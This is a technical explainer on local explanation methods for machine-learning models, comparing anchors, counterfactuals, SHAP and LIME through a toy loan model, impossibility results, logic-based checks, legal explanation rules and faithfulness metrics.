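Most of the running time goes on sampling and queries. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on census data, and 513 seconds for a Llama 3 language model that classified sentiment. They reduced the second figure to 59 seconds by storing partly built rules and adapting them to similar inputs, but the anchors grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average. They set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default. At that setting, the formal guarantee is only a 40% probability that a rule reaches the threshold, compared with 95% at the original setting, so a report of an anchor should include δ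 as well as τ.

### Threshold, ranges and sampled values

A higher threshold produces longer and narrower rules. In the loan model, a threshold of 0.5 would make "low debt" an anchor by itself. Predictions close to the decision boundary need long rules at any strict threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model rated 57% likely to earn more than $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, out of twelve features, so it applied to very few other people. They suggest LIME may be more informative in such cases.

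An anchor can also be empty, meaning that it has no conditions. If a lender refuses 97% of applicants, an empty anchor already has a precision of 0.97 for a refusal. According to the documentation of Alibi, a Python library that implements the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, empty anchors are typical of very imbalanced data. An empty anchor meets the definition but doesn't help a refused applicant.

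Numerical features cause a different problem, because Alibi divides each one into ranges at chosen percentiles of the training data, and an anchor can only use those ranges. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations for this reason. Sometimes no rule can reach the required precision. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, and an applicant earning £31,000 falls in the range from £20,000 to £32,000. If incomes are evenly spread over that range, only a sixth of the people in it earn enough, so the rule "income between £20,000 and £32,000" has a precision of 1/6. Conditions on other features can't improve it. Alibi then returns a rule that falls short of the required precision, so users should check the precision it reports.

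Precision also depends on where the altered inputs come from. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and copy the rest from a randomly chosen row of real data. This preserves the correlations among the copied features but breaks their correlations with the fixed ones. In the lender example used earlier to compare marginal and conditional SHAP, half of the past applicants had both high income and low debt, and the other half had neither. If the method tests the rule "high income and no late payments" by overwriting those two features in random rows, half of the altered applicants have high debt, and the precision is 1/2. If it draws only real applicants who satisfy the rule, all of them have low debt, and the precision is 1. The rule is then as precise as "low debt and no late payments", so income can appear in an anchor for a decision that ignores it.

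Ribeiro and colleagues argue in their first paper on anchors that covering the parts of an image outside the rule with another picture gives more robust explanations than greying them out, as LIME does.

### Wachter's objective

To find out how to change a decision, an applicant needs a counterfactual rather than an anchor. If an applicant to the toy lender has high debt and late payments, "high debt" is an anchor for her refusal with a precision of 1. But if she paid off the debt, the lender would still refuse her for the late payments.

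Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that brings the model's output f(x′) to a target y′ while staying close to the original x. They minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is a distance. They solve this repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training a neural network, and they use a standard training algorithm for it. In training, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to suit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the input.

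Such an algorithm uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. It is therefore not strictly a black-box method, and it doesn't suit a random forest, whose output changes in steps. Other searches only need to query the model. For the loan model, for instance, we can try every possible change.

### Choosing the distance

The distance determines which counterfactual is closest. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this on their model that predicts law students' grades from race, undergraduate grade average (GPA) and law school entrance exam score (LSAT). For one student with an above-average predicted grade, they looked for the closest input that would give an average prediction. The student's race was the same in all three counterfactuals they found.

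| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A grade average of −1.6 is impossible. The unscaled distance produces it because grade averages span only a few points while exam scores span dozens, so even an enormous change in the grade average looks small. Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance in the last row:

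d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Outliers affect it less than they affect the standard deviation.

This distance also tends to give sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. With squared differences, changing one feature by 2 units adds 4 to the distance, while changing two features by 1 unit each adds only 2, so the search tends to spread small changes over many features. With absolute differences, both options add 2, and the search can concentrate on the feature with the most effect. The student's grade average therefore stays at exactly 3.7.

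The formula needs adjusting for yes/no features. If more than half the records share a value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) counts any change in a categorical feature as a distance of 1. This simple rule treats getting a doctorate as no harder than changing occupation, so users can set their own weights.

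### Possible values and fixed features

A search that treats every feature as a continuous number can return meaningless values. Race was coded as 0 or 1 in the law school data, but the first counterfactuals gave it values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, then taking the closer result. For a model of diabetes risk, they also kept each feature within its range in the training data.

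People often want to rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Mothilal and colleagues let the user list the features that may change and set limits on them. This makes the advice more practical but can hide discrimination. In the law school examples, the counterfactuals found with the recommended distance changed both black students' race to white as well as their exam scores, which a search with race held fixed could not have revealed.

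Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both someone who wants a better result next time and someone who wants to challenge the decision. The first person needs to know about features she can change, while the second often needs to know about race, gender or age. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that even if the extra year is the smaller change, he should be able to use the counterfactual about race to contest the decision. Their argument is convincing, because the distance was never designed to measure which reasons are legitimate. It also means that several searches may be necessary. A model that rejects a black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a black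 man, but accept her if she were a white man, and the number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected features.

### Staying close to real data

An input can be close to the original and still be unlike anything real. An adversarial example, for instance, is an image with changes that people can barely see but that completely change its classification. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding one is the same calculation as finding a counterfactual, with a different measure of distance. The altered images seem to lie just outside the set of real images, which is why the model handles them strangely. Wachter and colleagues conclude that being possible is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close, and that counterfactuals for images won't be reliable until researchers can better describe what real images have in common.

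*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) distinguishes methods that look for the smallest change from those that prioritize inputs well supported by the data. The smallest change usually ends just across the decision boundary, possibly where the model has seen few examples. A well-supported counterfactual requires the person to change more but resembles real people. It seems more useful to a loan applicant planning her next two years, while the smallest change shows more exactly where the model's boundary lies.

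### DiCE and sets of counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues developed DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) to give people several options at once. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together, by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired outcome y, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The third rewards diversity, measured by det(K), the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance s apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + s)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are 1 unit apart, and close to 1 if they are far apart. Separating two near-duplicates therefore improves DiCE's diversity term much more than moving two distant counterfactuals further apart.

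Mothilal and colleagues chose a hinge loss for yloss. It falls to zero once the model predicts the desired outcome by a set margin. A squared error would keep pushing the predicted probability towards 1, requiring larger changes than the person needs to make. After the search, DiCE can make a counterfactual sparser by resetting slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the desired outcome holds.

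Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets, requesting up to ten counterfactuals per input. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct. On the bail data, which had only one numerical feature, most of the next best method's ten counterfactuals were duplicates or failed to change the prediction. Greater diversity put DiCE's counterfactuals further from the original input. The settings λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 are one way to balance diversity against closeness to that input.

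Some of the suggestions were impractical. For an unmarried 22-year-old with a high school education, one way to get a prediction of more than $50,000 a year was to work 57 hours a week, finish professional school and get married while still 22. Mothilal and colleagues then filtered out counterfactuals in which someone gained a degree without getting older, or lost a degree. This removed more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education on this dataset.

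### Why there are usually many answers

A decision usually depends on several features, which can be changed in many combinations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than five of ten warning signs, and an applicant has all ten. Removing any five would get her the loan, which gives 252 counterfactuals of the same size. A better search algorithm would not reduce that number, because all 252 are correct.

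Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as an irreducible set of inputs: changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only part of it does not. This excludes unnecessary changes, but a decision can still have several explanations. In one of their examples, a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad at a casino. Changing either the location to the cardholder's own country or the casino to the cardholder's usual type of purchase would remove the flag. They suggest ranking the alternatives by how relevant they are to the user.

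Whoever provides the explanation therefore has to choose, by setting a distance measure, ranking the results or showing several. A distance measure can break ties, but it builds in a view of which changes are small. For that reason, Huang and Grote call the idea of a sensible "minimal change" questionable, and they propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals and causes

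A counterfactual is a claim about the model. If it is valid, the model is certain to give a different output for the altered input, because someone can check by running the model on that input. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this causal in a narrow sense, since the changed input causes the changed decision. It doesn't show what causes anything outside the computer.

The loan model shows how the two can differ. An applicant with a low income, high debt and no late payments would get the loan if her debt were low, but not if only her income changed. But suppose that in real life she would use a higher income to pay off her debt. A better-paid job would then get her the loan. The search does not find this because it changes income while keeping debt the same.

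*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) also distinguishes counterfactuals computed on a trained model, as in DiCE, from those that follow from a causal model of how the data arise. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, call the first kind "contrastive explanations" to avoid confusion. Huang and Grote describe other researchers' proposal to recommend the easiest effective action instead of the nearest input, using a causal model to work out the action's knock-on effects.

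Wachter and colleagues leave out causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and aren't necessary for every purpose. For example, a person checking her records for mistakes can reasonably treat an error in one field as independent of the others. This argument holds for checking a decision but is much weaker for giving advice, because the knock-on effects of a change may determine whether the advice succeeds.

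### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

The approved applicant has two equally near counterfactuals. In one her debt is no longer low, and in the other her payment record is no longer clean. Income appears in neither, because she would still be approved without a high income. The same method gives the nearest counterfactuals for everyone else, with each changed feature adding 1 to the distance. Every anchor in this table has a precision of 1.

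| Applicant | Decision | Anchor (coverage) | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| low debt, no late payments | approved | low debt and no late payments (1/4) | high debt, or late payments |
| low debt, late payments | refused | late payments (1/2) | no late payments |
| high debt, no late payments | refused | high debt (1/2) | low debt |
| high debt, late payments | refused | high debt, or late payments (1/2 each) | low debt and no late payments |

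The table leaves out income because it doesn't change any of the answers. Marginal SHAP also gave income no credit for the decision, although income got the largest share of the approved applicant's score when the reference was all zeros. Counterfactuals can also explain scores. For a target score of 0.6, the nearest counterfactual is the same applicant without her high income.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that people often use attributions of a prediction to explain a decision, and that this can mislead them in two ways. A feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, as with income here. Even weights computed for the decision don't show what would change it. If income and loan amount have the largest weights in a refusal, the applicant still can't tell whether changing one of them, or even both, would reverse it.

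The gap is wider when a decision depends on more than one model. A company might decide whom to send a promotion by multiplying the predicted chance of a purchase by its predicted size. Explaining either prediction alone would not explain the company's choice. Even with a single model, the decision depends on the cut-off as well as the score. If the toy lender raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the approved applicant would need all three of her advantages to stay approved. Her anchor would then include income, and losing her high income would become a third counterfactual. The SHAP values for her score would not change.

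## Matching the method to the question

The approved applicant in the toy loan model has a high income, low debt and no late payments, and she scores 0.9. Someone looking at her case could ask several questions, and the right method depends on which one they ask.

| What someone wants to know | What to use | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What moved her score away from a reference? | SHAP | compared with an all-zero applicant, income added 0.30, low debt 0.25 and no late payments 0.25 |
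| How does the model treat applicants much like her? | LIME with a narrow neighbourhood, or direct queries | without the high income she would score 0.3 less; without either the low debt or the clean record, 0.5 less |
| What was enough for the approval? | an anchor | low debt and no late payments |
| What would have reversed it? | a counterfactual | high debt, or late payments |

People often read SHAP scores as if they were the losses in the second row. Those losses add up to 1.3 because they count the same 0.5 twice, once for high debt and once for late payments, but the applicant scores only 0.8 more than the all-zero applicant. SHAP's scores must add up to 0.8, so SHAP splits that 0.5 equally between the two features. A reader who takes low debt's 0.25 as the loss from high debt will underestimate that loss by half, even though SHAP's calculation is correct.

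The features that are enough to guarantee a decision can also differ from those that would reverse it if changed. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. If all three features are 1, changing x₁ alone reverses the output, so the smallest counterfactual contains only x₁. But x₁ alone doesn't guarantee the output, because it contributes only 0.4 and reaching 0.5 also requires x₂ or x₃. An anchor with perfect precision would therefore have two conditions.

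### The same fit over different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues describe LIME and KernelSHAP as one procedure. The user chooses a family of simple models G, a distribution of altered inputs around the original, and a loss that measures how far a simple model g is from the black-box model f. The explanation is the g with the lowest average loss. Six other methods, most of which use gradients, fit the same description. LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the altered inputs, so they can disagree about a prediction even though each gives the best fit under its own weighting.

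The "no free lunch" theorem makes this precise. It uses the distance between the model and the family of simple models:

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G achieves over all inputs

The theorem states that for any explanation g*, however well it fits around the input x, there is another neighbourhood of x in which the worst loss of g* is at least d(f, G). To prove it, Han and colleagues find the input where g* has the highest loss and build a neighbourhood along the straight line from x to that input. The worst loss of g* in this neighbourhood is therefore its worst loss on any input, which can't be smaller than d(f, G), the worst loss of the best g.

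In the toy loan model, every linear formula is off by at least 0.125 for some kind of applicant. The formula −0.4 + 0.3·I + 0.5·D + 0.5·L is exactly right for the approved applicant and for everyone who differs from her in only one feature. For people with both high debt and late payments, its scores are 0.5 too low and fall below zero. LIME with equal weights instead spreads the error evenly across applicants.

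The theorem rules out calling a method the most faithful one without specifying the neighbourhood. It is less discouraging than its name suggests, though, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may have to extend to inputs far from any the user cares about. And if the model is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods by whether they recover the model when the model is simple enough to recover. LIME and KernelSHAP, in the form the paper analyses, switch a feature off by setting it to zero, and they fail this check for a linear model with continuous features. A feature with a coefficient of 2 and a value of 3 gets a score of 6 rather than the coefficient itself. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add small amounts of noise for continuous data, and LIME or KernelSHAP for yes/no data.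 This seems too strong as general advice, because the check favours people who want slopes. A score of 6 is correct for someone who wants to know how far the feature moved the output from its value when the feature is zero.

Their experiments also show that which method performs best can depend on the test. On a neural network that predicted life expectancy, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction moved. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best at identifying unimportant features when they replaced those features with zero, but two gradient methods did best when they added random noise instead.

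### What SHAP scores can reveal about local behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a SHAP score may provide no information about how the model behaves near the input. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. For example, a refused applicant might ask whether raising or lowering a feature would help her, or a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease.

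They set this up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near the input, for example that its output rises with the feature. The alternative is some other behaviour, such as falling. The user sees the attribution and nothing else about the model, and then decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that, for any way of interpreting the attribution,

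specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no interpretation is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, requires the scores to add up. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from a reference input. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because its weights don't have to add up to anything.

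The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the background data lies outside the range of interest. One training record outside the range can be enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough for any behaviour inside the range to continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

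An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a model uses only income, the applicant earns £40,000, and the background consists of two people who earn £20,000 and £60,000. Income's SHAP score is then the output at £40,000 minus the average of the other two outputs. Two models could both output 0.5 at £40,000 and average 0.3 across the two background people, even if one model's output rises with income near £40,000 and the other's falls. Income scores 0.2 in both, so you can't tell from the score whether earning a little more would help. Changing either model's outputs at £20,000 and £60,000 could give income any other score without changing how the model behaves near £40,000. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses the same idea for models with many features.

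A plain gradient passes the test that SHAP fails here if the range is small enough, because it measures the slope at the input and ignores the background data. It does not help an applicant who wants to know the effect of a large change.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained models might behave better than the ones in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a simple family of one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of backgrounds, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

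They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria, and the age of shellfish) and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To measure how the networks actually behaved, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. In these experiments, LIME drew its samples close to the input, which it doesn't do by default for tabular data.

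In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues predicted the direction of an effect by checking whether the score was above a threshold, which suits a slope but not a SHAP score. In a linear model, SHAP compares a feature's value with its average, so someone with a below-average income gets a negative score for income precisely when more income would help. The rule would therefore be wrong for roughly half of all people even on a linear model, where the right answer is easy to work out from the score. The theorem doesn't have this weakness. The experimental results are good evidence against the common habit of reading a positive score as "more of this would help", but weaker evidence about what a careful user could infer.

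The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. To recover a feature's coefficient, the user has to divide its score by the distance between the feature's value and its average, which is impossible when the value is exactly average.

SHAP is mathematically sound on this point, because its scores are defined only to divide up the difference from a base value, not to answer local questions. The two income models above do differ from their backgrounds by the same 0.2. But this doesn't justify the way people use the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues point to Liu and colleagues' work on cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion is about what would happen if someone removed the rule, and a score near zero doesn't support it. *VARSHAP (2025)* accepts the criticism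 and proposes a different attribution, based on how much the output varies locally.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range, one can try n random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. If the feature can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit, then

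sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

This is because an output with a limited rate of change can't jump to ε and back. It must differ from its starting value across a range of inputs, and random queries are likely to land in that range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give over 90% sensitivity. That is a third of the 60,000 model inputs Patel used for each KernelSHAP explanation. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, and it doesn't apply to tree models, whose outputs change abruptly. But for someone with a specific question, such as whether an extra £2,000 of income would change the result, running the model on the changed input takes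 less computation and is more reliable than any attribution.

### Features that play no part in the decision

Other critics compare SHAP with formal logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee. All other features are irrelevant, and they never appear in a minimal set of changes that could reverse the prediction. For the toy lender's approval, debt and late payments are relevant and income is irrelevant.

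Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that exact Shapley values can conflict with this definition. One of their examples has three yes/no features and could describe a lender that approves returning customers if they have a clean record with it, and new customers if they have a good credit rating. The lender refuses a returning customer who has a bad record and a good credit rating. Her credit rating is irrelevant because the lender doesn't use it for returning customers. Yet if all eight kinds of customer are equally common, the credit rating gets a Shapley value of +1/8, compared with −1/4 for being a returning customer and −3/8 for the bad record.

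SHAP assigns some importance to the credit rating because it also considers the expected outcome when it is not known that she is a returning customer. In that case, a good rating makes approval more likely. The reverse problem occurs for a returning customer with a clean record and a good rating. Being a returning customer is relevant to her approval, but its Shapley value is zero. It raises her expected chance of approval by 1/4 if only her record is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only her rating is known, so the two effects cancel. *Regional Explanations (2026)* describes this cancellation as a general limitation of Shapley values for single predictions.

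Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 possible yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one by size of score for at least one input. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because each function has 16 inputs and one bad input is enough to count the function. Counted by input, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in about 10% of cases. On models trained on six small datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 59%.

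Non-zero scores for irrelevant features aren't errors if the user wants to know what moved the expected output, but they are misleading when someone uses the ranking to decide which features the decision depended on. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a two-feature example that is harder to dismiss. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and the second feature matters only when the first is 0. For an input where both are 1, SHAP gives the first feature a score of zero and all the credit to the second, which few users would expect from a list of contributions.

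These critics blame the choice of v, the value of a set of features, rather than the Shapley value itself. The axioms leave that choice open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* notes. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) keep the Shapley formula but replace v with functions that depend on whether the prediction stays the same, instead of on the average output. Suppose v is 1 for a sufficient set of features and 0 for any other set. For the refused returning customer, her customer status and her record then get 1/2 each, and her credit rating gets zero. For the approved applicant to the toy lender, low debt and no late payments get 1/2 each, and income gets zero.

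This removes the conflict by making SHAP measure what anchors measure. The new scores no longer add up to the difference between a prediction and its average, and they don't indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Marques-Silva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the new scores and SHAP's, as one might expect, since they measure different things. The new scores can also be much harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that one class of models has a fast algorithm for exact SHAP scores, but deciding whether a feature is relevant in those models is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for scores that respect relevance would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

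### Checking anchors exactly

Anchors are meant to be sufficient conditions for a prediction, so a logic solver can check them directly. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted-tree models into logical constraints and used a solver to search for any possible input that satisfied an anchor but received a different prediction. They ran the same check on LIME by treating its top features as a rule, using the same number of features as in a rule already known to be correct and minimal.

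| Dataset | Inputs explained | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME rules with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| income (adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending Club | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| reoffending, COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

For example, Anchors explained a small animal classifier's prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A correct rule needed six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

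In the table, 99.7% of anchors on the German credit data fail the exact check because each has at least one counterexample somewhere among the possible inputs. An anchor can fail this check and still give the right answer for almost all the inputs it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues promised only high precision, which a rule with a precision of 0.99 achieves. Still, the anchors on this dataset had 2.2 conditions on average, while the correct rules had 9.0, so a reader who takes such an anchor as a guarantee will overlook most of the conditions that a guarantee requires.

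Many of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True (2022)* repeated this kind of check with background knowledge about which combinations of feature values are possible. Few explanations were correct without that knowledge, but when it was included, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. This makes anchors look considerably better, although a user who needs a rule without exceptions still can't rely on them.

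Someone who needs such a rule can compute it exactly if they have access to the model. For the boosted trees, checking an anchor took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, and repairing a wrong one took at most about eight seconds if the user didn't need the shortest possible rule. But the method isn't model-agnostic, because it translates the model's inner workings into logic. For a black-box model, the realistic option is an anchor reported with its precision and sampling distribution.

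### Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can answer the right question correctly and still not help the person who receives it. *How can I choose an explainer? (2021)* tests this with fraud analysts, using a model already in production. The design separates the effect of showing analysts the model's score from the effect of adding an explanation. Without that separation, any improvement over using the transaction data alone might come entirely from the score. The hypotheses also cover whether explanations make analysts agree with each other more often, which would be a benefit only if they agreed on the right decisions.

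*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods (2022)* studied the same three methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models), with three professional fraud analysts. One hypothesis was that improvised explanations would be worse than those from the established methods. This comparison is a good control because, if improvised explanations help just as much, the benefit can't come from faithfulness to the model. With only three analysts, any result could reflect their individual habits. Fraud analysts also want to know where to look in a transaction, so a method that suits them may not suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

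### Legal requirements

The law sets some requirements for the content of an explanation but doesn't prescribe a method. The case about the 10-euro mobile contract, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice required a concise and intelligible description of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the woman in the case how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

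That suggestion is close to a counterfactual, which a SHAP score doesn't provide. But a single counterfactual describes only one change, so it hardly counts as an account of the procedure and principles. Several counterfactuals, or a table of direct queries, would come closer. The words "actually applied" also imply that the explanation has to be faithful, so a convincing description of a different procedure wouldn't comply.

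The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, covers the AI system's role in the decision as well as the decision's main elements. None of the four methods can describe that role. The explanation has to come from someone who knows what cut-off the lender used, whether a person reviewed the case and what else affected the outcome.

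In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four. Telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender that takes its reasons from a ranked list of SHAP scores can give a false one. Suppose the toy lender refuses someone with a low income, high debt and late payments, and explains her score by comparing her with an applicant who has none of these problems. Income accounts for 0.30 of the difference, and debt and late payments for 0.25 each. The lender would then give low income as the main reason, although this model never refuses anyone because of income. If the lender applied SHAP to the decision instead of the score, income would get zero, and debt and late payments would get equal values.

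## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

LIME and SHAP often disagree about which feature mattered most. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) found that the two methods ranked different features first for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset. No standard test exists to settle such disagreements. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups. The main tests of faithfulness compare the explanation's predictions with the model's, measure how the model's output changes when features are altered, or compare the explanation with a known right answer.

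### Fit of the surrogate

LIME's surrogate makes predictions of its own, so we can compare them with the model's. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement between a surrogate g and a black-box model f as

D(g, f) = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

The average runs over new altered inputs x′ that played no part in fitting g. Since it is hard to tell whether a given value of D is good, Burger also compares the surrogate with a simple reference r, such as a constant prediction:

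skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. If the reference is the model's average output, skill equals R² on new inputs. For the toy loan model, the equal-weight surrogate has a D of 0.016 and the constant 0.375 has a D of 0.069, which gives a skill of 0.775.

The result depends heavily on where the new inputs lie. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted surrogates around 50 locations near the network's decision boundary. Across each whole neighbourhood, the average disagreement was 0.054 and the skill was 0.74, but close to the explained points the disagreement rose to 0.109 and the skill fell to 0.26. Only about 4% of the new inputs fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall average. A surrogate can therefore score well overall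 and still fit poorly around the input it is meant to explain.

*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) tested image classifiers and found that LIME's fit around the input got worse as the kernel got wider. SHAP's fit was worse than that of LIME with a kernel width of 4.

The test checks the surrogate's predictions, but users mostly read its weights, which a good fit also leaves uncertain. In 250 explanations of predictions on the Adult census data, Burger found that changing how LIME sampled its copies of the input changed the surrogate's weights without a comparable change in its disagreement with the model.

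SHAP automatically passes one version of this test, because its exact sum guarantees a match with the model at the explained input. But an explanation of the approved applicant's score could assign 0.8 to income and zero to both debt and late payments. Those values would also add up exactly to the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, even though they would be badly wrong about debt and late payments. Checking the sum can reveal a software error or a dropped feature, but a correct sum is not evidence of faithfulness.

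### Altering features and watching the output

If an attribution ranks the features correctly, altering the top-ranked ones should change the output a lot and altering the others should change it little. Two common measures are the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, PGI and PGU, which Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, include in their benchmarking software:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ alters the k highest-ranked features

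PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ alters the other features

To plot a deletion curve, researchers remove the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the model's output after each step. The average drop along the curve is often called AOPC, and researchers may subtract the average drop for the reverse order. The Faithfulness Estimate checks whether features with larger scores also produce larger changes in the output. It runs from −1 to 1, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). All these tests can score any ranking of features, including LIME's and SHAP's.

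The choice of k can determine which ranking scores better. For example, we can compare two rankings for the toy lender's approved applicant, removing features by setting them to 0. SHAP with an all-zero reference ranks income first, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood ranks it last.

| Features removed | Drop in score: income, debt, payments | Drop in score: debt, payments, income |
|---|---|---|
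| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| average | 0.63 | 0.60 |

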